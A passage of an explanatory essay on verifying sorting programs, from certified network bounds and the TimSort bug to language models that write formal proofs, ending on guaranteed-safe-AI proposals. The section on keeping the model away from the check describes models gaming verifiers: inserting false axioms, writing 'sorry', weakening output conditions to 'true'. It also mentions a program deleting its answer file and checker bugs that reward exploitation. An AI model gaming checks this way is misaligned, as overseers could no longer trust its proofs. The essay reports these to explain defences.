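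A bug in a proof that no better sorting network exists is more dangerous than a bug in a search for one, which does little harm because people can test any network the search finds. If the program behind the proof wrongly discards a candidate, its final answer is still "none", and nothing in that answer reveals the mistake.

Codish and colleagues had their program write a log. Each line records a network that the program removed, the network that made it unnecessary, and the renaming of wires that shows why. A separate Java program repeated the proof from this log in just over six hours. This was much faster than the original run because the checker only had to confirm each renaming, not find it. The checker also made sure that the removals were not circular, since two equivalent networks could otherwise each have justified removing the other.

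The Java program could also contain a bug, and so could a program written to check it. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015), in *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks*, addressed this problem with Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They wrote a new checker in Coq, proved that its answers are correct, and had Coq translate it into the programming language Haskell. Writing the formal proof exposed minor gaps in the hand-written proofs of 2014.

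The correctness theorem holds for any log, even one full of errors. If a line is wrong, the checker ignores it and keeps the network that the line would have removed. A faulty log can therefore stop the checker from completing the proof, but it cannot make the checker confirm a false bound.

The first version of the checker was too slow for nine inputs, with an estimated running time of 20 years, because it went through the whole collection of networks again for each of about 70 million lines in the log. *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (2015) describes how Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp then sorted the log into the order in which the checker generates networks, so that the checker could make all the removals in a single pass. With this and other changes, the checker verified the complete proof in about a week. The program that sorts the log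 does not need to be verified, because the verified checker still tests every line it uses.

Each step in Harder's certificate is instead a claim that sorting every list in some set takes at least a certain number of comparators, with a reason that may refer to earlier steps. The table shows a small certificate of this kind, worked by hand, which proves that sorting three inputs takes at least three comparators.

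| Step | Set of lists | Comparators needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000, 001, 010, 011, 111 | at least 1 | There are five lists, but only four sorted lists of length three |
| 2 | 000, 001, 011, 101, 111 | at least 1 | Same as step 1 |
| 3 | 000, 001, 010, 011, 110, 111 | at least 2 | (1,3) gives the set in step 1, (2,3) gives the set in step 2, and (1,2) changes nothing |
| 4 | All eight lists | at least 3 | Any first comparator gives the set in step 3, after renaming wires |

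The reasoning in steps 1 and 2 works because a network without comparators can only rearrange wires, so five different lists stay different and cannot all become sorted. Checking the table only requires applying a few comparators and counting lists, without any search.

Harder wrote the checker in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proved that any bound it accepts is true. Producing the certificate for 11 inputs took almost three days, much longer than the search. Most of that time went into discarding redundant bounds, which reduced 2.5 billion sets to a certificate of 12.7 million steps and just under 3 GiB.

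| Inputs | Sets examined in the search | Certificate steps | Search time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 24 | under 0.1 s | under 1 s |
| 7 | 550 | 212 | under 0.1 s | under 1 s |
| 9 | 206,279 | 11,934 | 0.5 s | 3.1 s |
| 11 | 2,462,890,689 | 12,659,079 | 4 h 51 min | 34 min |

Harder's search also removes the doubt about the 914,444 shared starting networks (see the row for nine inputs). It does not use them, and it reaches the same minimum of 25 comparators with a different method and proof assistant.

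### AlphaDev and the 17 instructions

Claims that a machine-code program is the shortest possible are harder to state correctly, because processors have many more instructions than a comparator network has operations. The AlphaDev team wrote that they had used brute force to prove that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3". In the passage Neri quotes, they report that they had to enumerate roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts.

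Neri refuted the claim, as worded, with two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions, including a loop that puts the first two elements in order, then compares the second with the third. If those two are out of order, the loop swaps them and repeats. The program is short because it uses the same comparator code twice. On the list 9, 8, 7, however, the processor executes 20 instructions, more than the 17 in AlphaDev's program.

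The AlphaDev team might have meant only programs without branches, so Neri also wrote a branchless program with 15 instructions. It compares each of the three pairs, combines the results into a number, and uses that number to look up each element's sorted position from a 24-byte table. For 9, 8, 7, the table sends the 9 to the third position, the 8 to the second and the 7 to the first. The 15 instructions don't include the table, which is data.

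AlphaDev's optimality claim can hold only for programs built from the instructions its search allowed, and for those it is probably true. Ullrich and Hack found that a three-element kernel needs at least 11 instructions if it can only copy, compare and conditionally move values between registers. Adding three loads and three stores gives 17. In its simplest form, their search tries all shorter programs first and takes less than a minute, so this result is easy to repeat. A constraint solver found the same number of 11-instruction kernels as their search, which suggests that the search does not miss valid programs.

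Even among programs without loops or tables, the total of 17 is based on loading each element separately. Intel and AMD processors can also compare a register directly with a value in memory, as Neri's loop does, and a search limited to registers does not cover programs that do this.

The shortest program is also not necessarily the fastest. Neri wrote a straightforward C++ version that compilers turn into 18 instructions. In his benchmarks on two processors, AlphaDev's program took 7% to 29% longer than his.

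### Twenty instructions for four elements

For four elements, Ullrich and Hack searched all kernels with 19 instructions and found none that sorts. The search took two weeks, and they turned off a shortcut that can discard correct kernels. Any kernel shorter than 19 instructions could be padded to that length with useless ones, so the minimum is 20.

The count leaves out four loads and four stores. Including them brings the total to 28 instructions, the length of both AlphaDev's program and the human benchmark. AlphaDev probably found no saving for four elements because none was possible with these instructions.

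Ullrich and Hack tested only lists without equal elements, so a faulty kernel could pass. As with the SAT formulas for nine inputs, this does not weaken the lower bound, because a correct kernel must sort all 24 permutations of four distinct elements, and no kernel with 19 instructions does.

The choice of instructions limits the result. The search left out conditional moves that also copy on a tie. The size that Ullrich and Hack give for the search space corresponds to a single spare register, so a kernel with two spare registers might be shorter. Allowing minimum and maximum instructions also changes the count. Ullrich and Hack's paper includes a three-element kernel that uses them and has eight instructions, three fewer than the shortest possible with conditional moves.

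The bound of 20 is also less secure than the bounds for networks. It rests on a two-week run of one program, and a bug that discarded a correct kernel would have gone unnoticed. A certificate would let others check the result without repeating or trusting the search.

### A test set that was one test short

The theorem that a set of tests is complete can also be wrong. The faulty 1987 test set for merging two sorted lists came from a paper by Chung and Ravikumar. djbsort's documentation points out the error and refers to a correct set that Even, Levi and Litman published in 2007.

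One missing test can let a faulty program through. A complete test set for merging two one-element lists needs both 0 with 1 and 1 with 0. A tester who used only 0 with 1 would accept a program that does nothing. Running more programs on the incomplete set would not reveal the gap, because the mistake is in the mathematics behind the test set.

A proof assistant can catch this kind of error. Isabelle/HOL has checked every theorem that Harder's checker depends on, so the checker does not rely on the proofs in his paper.

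### What still has to be trusted

Formal verification reduces the number of things that people have to trust, but doesn't eliminate them. Harder lists what must still be trusted for the 11-input result. The list leaves out the search program, the certificate and the program that reads the certificate from a file. If the reading program garbled the certificate, the checker would either reject it or accept some other valid proof of the same bound.

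People still have to read the statement the proof assistant has verified and decide whether it is the claim they meant to prove. Harder's statement is a few lines long and defines a comparator, a network and a sorted list. These definitions allow a comparator to connect a wire to itself, for example, and Harder explains why this does not affect the minimum. The statement mentions only zero-one lists, but the lower bound does not depend on the zero-one principle, because a network that sorts every list must sort those too. The wording can determine whether a claim is true. AlphaDev's claim was false as a statement about all programs but probably true of the ones the team had searched.

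Proofs about machine code also depend on a model of the processor. djbsort's tools use angr, which translates machine instructions into simpler operations, and djbsort includes a patch for instructions that angr did not support. If an instruction is translated incorrectly, the tools verify a different program from the one the processor runs. Checking the rewrite rules with an SMT solver would not catch the error, because those rules start from the translated code. Running a kernel on every order pattern tests the real processor, but the result covers all inputs only if the compare and copy instructions also work for values that were not tested.

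The reliability of Harder's checker also depends on the core of Isabelle/HOL, the translation into Haskell, and the Haskell compiler. Harder also edited the translated code by hand to make it faster and let it use several processor cores. The edits should change only the order in which the program does its work, but the argument for that is outside the formal proof, and Harder did not check the 11-input certificate without the edits.

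Compiler bugs and hardware faults are small risks because they matter only if they make the checker accept an invalid certificate during this one check. A crash does no harm. Harder used memory that detects and corrects errors and published the certificate so that anyone can repeat the check on a different machine.

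## Arrays of any length and use inside a software library

A library routine has to sort lists of any length, and no finite test set covers them all. Testing the 13 order patterns is enough to verify a kernel that sorts three elements, but every length needs its own test set. A program that sorts correctly at every length from 1 to 1,000 may still fail at 1,001.

Tests on short lists can miss errors in ordinary sorting software because libraries switch methods as lists grow. Kutenin (2022), in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, describes the sort function of libc++, the C++ library that adopted AlphaDev's kernels. For simple types such as integers, the function used insertion sort on lists of up to 30 elements and quicksort on longer ones. Tests on lists of at most 30 integers would never have run the quicksort code.

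### Induction and loop invariants

A proof that covers every length needs induction. The prover shows that a claim holds in the first case, and that whenever it holds in one case, it holds in the next. For a program with a loop, the claim is usually a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the start of the loop.

Insertion sort is a simple example. In each round, it takes the next element and swaps it left past every larger one. The bar in the table separates the elements already in order from the rest.

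| | List |
|---|---|
| start of round 1 | 5 \| 2, 4, 1 |
| start of round 2 | 2, 5 \| 4, 1 |
| start of round 3 | 2, 4, 5 \| 1 |
| end | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

The invariant is that at the start of round k, the first k elements are in order and the list contains the same elements as the input.

- At the start of round 1, the invariant holds because the program has changed nothing and a single element is always in order.
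- In round k, the program takes the value v at position k + 1 and keeps swapping it with its left neighbour while v is smaller. It stops when v reaches the front or the neighbour is no larger than v. Every element that v has passed is larger than v. Every element still to its left is no larger than the neighbour, and therefore no larger than v. The first k + 1 elements are now in order, and swaps cannot lose an element, so the invariant holds at the start of the next round.
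- After round n − 1, the first n elements are in order, and that is the whole list. The program always gets this far, because v can move at most k places in round k.

This proof is the same length for ten elements as for ten million. Induction is unnecessary when the array's length is fixed. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, write out every round of insertion sort for five elements and get a fixed sequence of ten comparators. This sequence is a comparator network, so testing it on the 32 lists of five zeros and ones is enough to verify it.

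Finding the right invariant is usually the difficult part of such a proof. For insertion sort, the invariant follows directly from the idea behind the program. A search program that finds a new loop doesn't supply the idea behind it, so someone would have to work out an invariant from the code.

### The TimSort bug

Even when programmers write down the invariant themselves, the code may not maintain it. TimSort is the default sorting method in Python and Android, and in Java for lists of objects. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of computers and phones use it. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues tried to prove the Java version correct and found that it could crash. They first published this result in 2015 and reported it again in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2017).

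TimSort scans the list from left to right for runs, which are stretches already in order. It extends short runs with insertion sort, so all but the last have at least 16 elements. It keeps a record of the runs still to be merged and merges neighbouring ones as it goes. The intended invariant is that each run in this record is longer than the next one, and longer than the next two together.

This rule is meant to limit how many runs can be waiting at once. If four runs are waiting when a fifth arrives, the last of the four has at least 16 elements. The one before it must then have at least 17, the one before that at least 34, and the first at least 52. These add up to 119, and the new run adds at least one more. A list with fewer than 120 elements therefore never needs room for a fifth run. Java's programmers used this kind of calculation to set the size of the record, with 5 places for lists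 of fewer than 120 elements and 40 for the longest.

After adding a run, TimSort merges runs until the rule holds again, but the Java code checked the rule only for the last three runs. De Gouw and colleagues give an example in which this check misses a violation.

| Step | Lengths of waiting runs |
|---|---|
| A run of 30 arrives | 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 |
| 25 is less than 20 + 30, so the program merges the runs of 25 and 20 | 120, 80, 45, 30 |
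| 80 is more than 45 + 30, and 45 is more than 30, so the program stops | 120, 80, 45, 30 |

The first run now breaks the rule, because 120 is less than 80 + 45. The list still comes out sorted after one violation like this, but violations can accumulate until more runs are waiting than the record can hold. De Gouw and colleagues constructed a list of 67,108,864 elements that needs 41 places in the record. Java had allowed only 40, so the program stopped with an error.

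After an earlier bug report, Java's developers had increased the space for medium-sized lists from 19 places to 24. That dealt with the symptom but not the cause. Android still had the old value, so a list of 65,536 elements, which can need 21 places, was enough to crash it.

Random testing would have had almost no chance of finding this bug, since it appears only when the lengths of the runs follow a complicated pattern over a very long list. De Gouw and colleagues found it through a failed proof in KeY, a largely automatic tool for proving statements about Java programs. KeY could not prove that the fourth run from the end was longer than the next two together, a condition the code didn't check. The repair was to check the last four runs instead of three.

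The developers of the Python, Android, Apache Lucene and Haskell versions repaired the rule. Android's developers did so in a slightly different way, which de Gouw and colleagues also proved correct. The developers of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, only enlarged the record again. They had no machine-checked proof that the new sizes were sufficient, and their correction contained another error.

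### What the proofs of production sorts cover

The proof of the repaired TimSort took nearly three million steps, about 29,000 of them done by hand. The code has 505 lines and its formal specifications have 508. Verifying most of the methods took about three person-months, largely because de Gouw and colleagues had to revise the specifications repeatedly. Two methods that merge runs were too complicated for KeY until its developers extended it. Although the two are mirror images, one team needed two and a half days for the first and another team needed about thirty days for the second.

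De Gouw and colleagues proved that TimSort always finishes without an error, but they did not prove that it sorts correctly. They had originally aimed to prove that the output is in order and has the same elements as the input, but gave up that aim after finding the bug. A method that returned at once and left the list unchanged would meet the same top-level specification. The proof is still valuable because the bug made TimSort crash.

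Some production code has been proved fully correct. Java sorts plain numbers with a different method, dual-pivot quicksort, which picks two values from the list, splits the rest into three groups around them, and sorts each group the same way. KeY's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* reports a machine-checked proof that this implementation is correct. The proof also revealed that a loop invariant stated in a source code comment does not hold. In TimSort, the comment stated the intended rule but the code failed to maintain it, so the comments were not a reliable guide to the code in either case.

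### Comparison functions that contradict themselves

A sorting proof also assumes something about how the program compares elements. Library sorts usually let the caller supply a comparison function, which decides whether one element comes before another. C++ requires this function to be a strict weak ordering, which means that for any elements x, y and z:

- x never comes before itself.
- x and y never each come before the other.
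- If x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z.
- If x ties with y and y ties with z, then x ties with z.

A common mistake in comparison functions is to write "less than or equal" instead of "less than", which makes every element come before itself. Quicksort picks an element, the pivot, and moves smaller elements to one side of it. libc++'s code scanned the list for an element that does not come before the pivot. It did not check for the end of the list, because with a correct comparison function the scan would always stop by the time it reached an element equal to the pivot. With "less than or equal", even that element comes before the pivot, so the scan can run past the end of the list into other memory. Kutenin gives an example of a faulty comparison function that works on 30 elements but crashes on 31, the length at which quicksort takes over. Users had tested such functions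 on short lists and found nothing wrong.

Experienced programmers make these mistakes too. *Tidbits #2 from JCrete 2022* (2022) describes one in Java's standard library. The library has a type for dates, accurate to the millisecond, and a subtype for timestamps, accurate to the nanosecond. A timestamp stores its fraction of a second separately, and until Java 8 the comparison function for dates ignored it. A date could therefore come after a timestamp for the same moment. When a list mixed the two types, TimSort could stop with an error message about an inconsistent comparison. De Gouw and colleagues removed the code that raises this error before doing their proof, so their theorem does not cover what TimSort does with such a function.

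The obvious way to check a comparison function is to test every group of three elements, which takes more than 10¹⁷ checks for a list of a million. In *cppcon sort 2023* (2023), a set of conference slides, Kutenin mentions a faster method whose running time grows with the square of the length, and suggests applying it only to the first hundred or so elements. According to the slides, Google had an outage from a faulty comparison function every few months.

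LLVM's *Categorize assertions related to strict weak ordering* describes full validation as requiring too much computation to be practical and offers several partial checks instead. The one that requires the least computation stops the program before it makes a dangerous read outside the list, but a faulty function can still produce a wrongly ordered list without triggering this check.

AlphaDev's kernels avoid most of these problems because, according to LLVM's source code, libc++ uses them only for numbers and only with the library's own standard comparisons. A caller who supplies an unusual comparison function gets different code.

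### Values that are not numbers

Floating-point numbers can cause trouble even with the standard comparison. They include a special value called NaN, for "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every "less than" comparison with NaN is false, so NaN appears to tie with both 3 and 1, although 3 and 1 do not tie. This breaks the last condition for a strict weak ordering, and the C++ standard does not define what the sort function does in that case.

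Insertion sort can leave an array containing NaN out of order. Given 3, NaN, 1, it leaves NaN in place because NaN is not less than 3, then leaves 1 in place because 1 is not less than NaN. The output is 3, NaN, 1, with 3 and 1 in the wrong order. The proof above fails at the step which infers that everything to the left of the neighbour is no larger than v.

NaN can even make a comparator lose an element. Suppose a program computes the smaller of a and b as "b if b < a, otherwise a", and the larger as "b if a < b, otherwise a". Both formulas work for ordinary numbers, but if a is NaN and b is 1, both comparisons are false and both results are NaN, so the 1 is lost. The zero-one principle and the tests with order patterns don't rule this out, because they assume that any two values have a definite order.

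The three-element routine that libc++ took from AlphaDev does not lose values in this way. Its first comparator makes one comparison and then either swaps the two values or leaves them alone. Checking the remaining steps by hand shows that they always output the three input values in some order, even if some are NaN. Integer tests would not have established this, and another kernel that passed the same tests might still lose values.

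### Programs that relied on the order of ties

A correct sort can still break the programs that call it. C++'s ordinary sort function is not stable, but programmers can come to depend on the order in which the current version happens to leave tied elements. Kutenin calls this an example of Hyrum's Law, which holds that if a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises.

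Before changing the sort function, Google's engineers looked for such cases by randomly shuffling each list just before sorting it. This makes no difference to a program that needs only a correctly sorted list, but it changes the order of ties. After running all of Google's tests dozens of times, they found a couple of thousand that depended on that order, and fixing them took about a year.

Many of these were golden tests, which compare a program's output with a stored copy of earlier output. When such a test fails, someone has to decide whether the new output is wrong or merely different, so the engineers could not automate the repairs. In a few places they had to keep the old sort function so that other teams could switch gradually.

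Some teams moved to C++'s stable sort, which keeps tied elements in their original order. In Google's benchmarks it was 10% to 15% slower, and it needs extra memory. The project also uncovered several hundred bugs, some critical, including faulty comparison functions.

The tests failed because the engineers had shuffled the input, and the same tests would have failed with any sorting code. AlphaDev's kernels caused none of these failures. They sort only plain numbers, and it makes no difference which of two equal integers comes first.

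### Two changes to libc++

libc++'s sort function changed in several ways at about the same time, which makes it easy to blame the wrong part. Vaish and Mankowitz (2023), in *A new implementation for std::sort*, present it in three parts. Introsort is quicksort with a slower but more dependable method to fall back on when the splitting goes badly. BlockQuickSort is a faster way of splitting the list around the pivot. The learned kernels sort the short pieces that remain.

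AlphaDev's kernels entered the library on 8 April 2022 through code review D118029, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Klauser, 2022). The new splitting method, which people designed without AlphaDev, followed on 22 December in *std::sort: add BlockQuickSort partitioning algorithm for arithmetic types* (Vaish, 2022).

Dionne (2023) withdrew the splitting method from version 16 of LLVM on 3 April 2023, in *Revert the bitset sort optimization*, because it could read or write outside the list when given an invalid comparison function. Dionne called this potentially dangerous. The old code could do this too, as the crash at 31 elements shows, but the new code went out of bounds in some programs whose comparison functions had previously seemed harmless.

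The new code sorted correctly whenever the caller kept to the rules, so this was not a fault in the code either. The maintainers withdrew it because callers had unknowingly broken the rules and nothing warned them. In a related patch, *Add assertions for potential OOB reads in std::sort* (2023), Dionne added checks where the code relies on a consistent comparison function. He estimated that 99.9% of users do not turn such checks on. The new splitting method returned in LLVM 17 and, according to LLVM's release notes, made sorting numbers up to 50% faster.

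A complete check of every kernel would not have prevented the withdrawal, because the problem lay in how other code in the same function handled its callers' mistakes. Such a check covers only the few instructions that sort three, four or five numbers. The kernels also have preconditions, as with the swap move, and the surrounding code must always meet them.

### Speed

Speed has to be measured separately from any proof of correctness, and proofs about the number of operations can even lead to the wrong prediction. Codish and colleagues calculated in 2015 that quicksort makes about 0.4 more comparisons per element if it sorts pieces of up to 14 elements with the best-known sorting networks, which should have made it slightly slower. When they measured it on an Intel processor, it was considerably faster, because networks need no branches and the processor can carry out several comparators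 at once.

The gain also depends on the processor. Mankowitz and Michi's figure of about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 elements matches the measurement for 32-bit integers on an ARM processor. For the same lists, Mankowitz and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.0% on an Intel processor and no statistically significant difference on an AMD one. Kutenin attributes most of the improvement to removing branches. AlphaDev also removed one copy instruction from the three-element sort, but Kutenin doubts that anyone could measure the effect, since a modern processor can copy a value while doing other work.

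Results also depend on the data. The kernel for four elements did poorly in some of the library's benchmarks. Gelmi (2022), who wrote the patch, explained in the review that these benchmarks sorted the same arrangement repeatedly. The processor could then predict every branch in the old code, so the new kernel gained no advantage from having no branches.

*Modify std::sort* (Vaish, 2022) benchmarks the new splitting method on inputs including lists of 262,144 integers. In one set of runs, sorting took 52% less time than before on random lists, but 45% longer on lists already in order and 95% longer on lists of identical values. A second set on the same page shows smaller slowdowns of 13% and 48%. The 50% figure in the release notes is therefore a best case for random data.

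The kernels' speed also depends on the compiler. libc++ contains the kernels in C++, and the compiler may translate a choice between two values into either a conditional move or a branch. Both translations sort correctly, but only the conditional move keeps the code free of branches. Kutenin says that engineers working on Google's compression library Snappy had to write very subtle code to get the compiler to produce conditional moves at all. A new compiler version could therefore make a kernel slower but still correct, and only measuring it again would reveal the slowdown.

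## What made the check possible, and what follows for learned behaviour

A new compiler can make a kernel slower, but the kernel still sorts, and nobody has to understand AlphaDev's neural network to be sure of that. Four conditions together make this possible:

1. The specification is complete, and people agree on it.
2. A theorem reduces all possible inputs to a finite set of tests, or to a formula that a solver can decide.
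3. The program does not change after the check.
4. The search cannot alter the specification, the tests or the checker.

If all four hold and the program passes, it does what people wanted on every input, whether it came from a neural network, a systematic search or a lucky guess.

### The conditions in the sorting cases

Nobody disputes the two-part specification for sorting integers, which requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input. Without the second part, even a perfect check would accept GenProg's empty list, just as the tests did. It is harder to agree on a specification for records with equal keys, because one programmer may need a stable sort and another may not care.

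The check can be reduced to a few tests because the correct way to rearrange a list depends only on its order pattern, and so do the steps of a program that only compares and copies values. This does not hold for the VarInt task and its decoder.

For lists of any length, an induction proof about one program can replace a theorem about a whole class of programs. The argument still works, but each new program needs its own proof.

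The third condition is easy to break by accident. AlphaDev's developers rewrote its machine code in C++ by hand, so a check of the machine code does not cover the version in the library. The condition also applies to whatever a program keeps between runs. The faulty two-element program that turned 5, 5 into 5, 0 would have given the right answer if its spare register had still held a 5 from an earlier run. A sorting program that kept learning from the lists it received would change slightly each time, so an earlier check would not cover the current version.

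AlphaDev met the fourth condition because its instructions could not access the tests. GenProg violated that condition by deleting the file of correct answers. Ganesan's agents are a less clear case because they wrote the checking program themselves, but anyone can retest their network.

### When checking is harder than finding

For small sorting kernels, checking a program is easier than finding one. A search has to choose among a vast number of programs, but a few dozen tests settle whether a finished one is correct.

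Checking a sorting network is not always practical, as the co-NP-completeness of network verification suggests. A computer can write out Batcher's network for 64 inputs in an instant, but testing it on every zero-one input would take thousands of years. Batcher's design comes with a proof, so nobody has to run that test. If a search had produced a network of that size with no recognisable structure, people might have no practical way to check whether it was correct.

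Checking is easy when the finder supplies the right evidence. Harder's certificate for 11 inputs took days to produce but only about half an hour to check. People can demand such evidence from any search and reject any result that lacks it, but they will then also reject some correct programs, as djbsort's tools did.

### The price of a checkable program

The amount of computation needed for checking matters most during a search, which has to check every candidate. That is why Mankowitz and colleagues restricted AlphaDev's conditional moves when sorting six to eight elements, which risked excluding the best programs.

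This trade-off seems reasonable for sorting, because if the restriction excludes the best kernel, users still get a correct one that is a little slower. The restriction would not have led to a slower kernel for three elements, but nobody knows its effect on speed for larger sizes. Zero-one tests are also enough to check Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's shorter program for seven elements, so the need for an easy check probably didn't keep AlphaDev from finding it.

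The restriction would be less worthwhile if it excluded most of the useful programs, or if a competitor could ignore it and sell something much better. The sorting results don't show how often either would happen outside sorting.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The check covers the finished program's output, not the neural network that found the program or whatever the network writes next.

The objection that sorting has little to do with bounding learned behaviour has some merit, because people checked an ordinary program. If AlphaDev's neural network had sorted lists itself, none of the theorems about kernels would apply, because a neural network does arithmetic on its inputs.

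But if a learned system can affect the world only through programs that have passed the check, its mistakes cannot cause a list to be sorted incorrectly, however hard the system itself is to understand. However, people want learned systems to do many things for which nobody has a specification as good as the one for sorting.

### Language models that write proofs

Large language models can now write both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. This can satisfy the second condition without a theorem about a whole class of programs. The model can also supply the loop invariants that people have to work out in other searches.

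*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on thousands of such tasks in three languages. In Dafny and in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the model adds hints such as loop invariants, and an SMT solver tries to prove the rest. In Lean, a proof assistant, the model writes a proof that a small program then checks. On most tasks, the models had five attempts.

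| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The models had little trouble writing the code, and most failures came from the proofs.

These figures are already out of date, at least for Lean. VERINA is a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but reached a complete proof for only 4.9%. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that raised the success rate on VERINA from 15% to 55% with a small computing budget, and that could also verify Heapsort, which sorts lists of any length. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) then reported that the EasyProver system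 had settled all 189 tasks.

"Settled" means that EasyProver proved either the given statement or its negation, so the result is not directly comparable with o3's 4.9%. It is still a very large improvement, and EasyProver achieved this using a commercially available model without extra training. The model splits a proof into parts and gives each to a copy of itself, which returns only the finished lemma or a counterexample, not its failed attempts. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

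Because VERINA had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues made harder tasks from programming-contest problems. A model writes a solution in Rust, a tool translates it into Lean, and another model writes statements about the translated program. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%), with a limit of 30 minutes each. The model that writes the statements makes some of them false on purpose, so an unproved statement is not necessarily a failure.

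These tasks make ordinary Rust code checkable by translating it into Lean, but the translation cannot handle hash tables, closures or unrestricted sharing of memory, so the team left out problems that needed them. Of the 2,356 problems they attempted, 2,045 got through every stage. The proofs are about the Lean translation, not the Rust program. The evidence that the two behave alike comes from running both on the same test inputs, so any conclusion about the Rust program still depends on the kind of testing that proof was supposed to replace.

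### Keeping the model away from the check

A language model that writes proofs has more ways to interfere with the check than AlphaDev had. Bursuc and colleagues list several that they had to block. A model can insert a command that tells the verifier to assume a falsehood, from which anything follows. In Lean, it can write "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Or it can replace the condition on the output with "true", which every program satisfies. They also anticipated that a model might disable the specification by opening a comment before it and closing the comment after it, but no model did this.

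EasyProver's developers separate stating, proving and checking more strictly. For the contest problems, one model writes the statement before the prover sees it. In every task the statement is fixed, so the prover can change only the proof. A separate program then checks the finished file, regardless of whether the prover reports success. It rejects any file that contains "sorry" or uses an axiom outside an approved list.

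This still leaves errors in the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem. The bug, since patched, affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Honest users would be unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but a system rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof would be rewarded for exploiting it. A correct proof of a program also doesn't cover the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in Lean's own runtime, found by testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with automatically generated inputs.

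### Specifications that accept too much

Weak specifications are a more common problem than broken checkers. In a random sample of their successful results, Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid, but for different tasks from the ones intended.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap when they rebuilt another team's system and ran it on 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their output, so Dafny had proved only such things as that they finish, which is far less than "99.1% verified" suggests. Just 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification, though the paper points out that a condition can be meaningful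 without such a reference, so 1.9% is not the share of useful proofs. The output conditions were missing because the system's instructions to the model didn't ask for them, not because the system was broken.

Even a condition that refers to a specification may be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 can be proved to meet that specification, although the right answer for 5, 3, 7 is 7. The flaw is the same as with GenProg's empty list, except that this program has a proof. In the team's own system, every program had to meet a named specification, but 11% of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may be due to the translation into Rust or to bad tests, but weak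 specifications seem the most likely cause.

The risk is greatest when a model writes the specification after seeing the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs and descriptions of what they should do. Sometimes the model wrote a specification that the faulty program satisfied, so checking the program against it would not reveal the bug. In one setting, GPT-5.4-mini did this 17 times because the code had misled it and 12 times because the specification was too weak. In another, the numbers were 21 and 13.

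Older models were weak at writing checks, even for correct code. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) asked models to add checks to correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.89 for valid syntax but 0.26 for completeness, which measures whether the checks catch faulty versions of the program. A typical useless check was that a list's length is at least zero.

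A partial remedy is to test whether the specification accepts outputs known to be right and rejects outputs known to be wrong. A sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order would fail this test, because it would accept an empty output for a non-empty input. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark on which this kind of testing caught errors that a language model acting as judge had missed. But even when a program is proved to meet its specification on every input, the specification itself has been tested only on a finite sample, and no theorem shows that the sample is complete.

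People can read the whole specification for sorting in a minute and see that nothing is missing. They can't do this for most software, even with better provers. The effort needed to produce proofs now seems to be falling much faster than specifications are becoming reliable.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to apply this pattern is a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems in critical roles to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things:

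- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

As with sorting, nobody has to understand the learned system. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee holds even if the system remains uninterpretable.

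Verifying a specification such as "Do not harm anyone" requires a world model, because the verifier has to calculate the consequences of a program's output. A sorting specification only relates a program's input to its output, both of which are inside the computer. The closest thing to a world model in the sorting cases is the model of the processor that djbsort's tools use, and even that small model can be wrong.

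Under the proposal, the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than certainty of safety, and it can account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 1,000, this lower limit is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε could be only about one in 100,000, and somebody would have to justify that number.

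Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 0 is no specification, and level 7 covers everything people might want in every context. The rules for sorting would be around level 3, which is for hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as systems work in more open-ended settings, and give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice.

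### The critics and the replies

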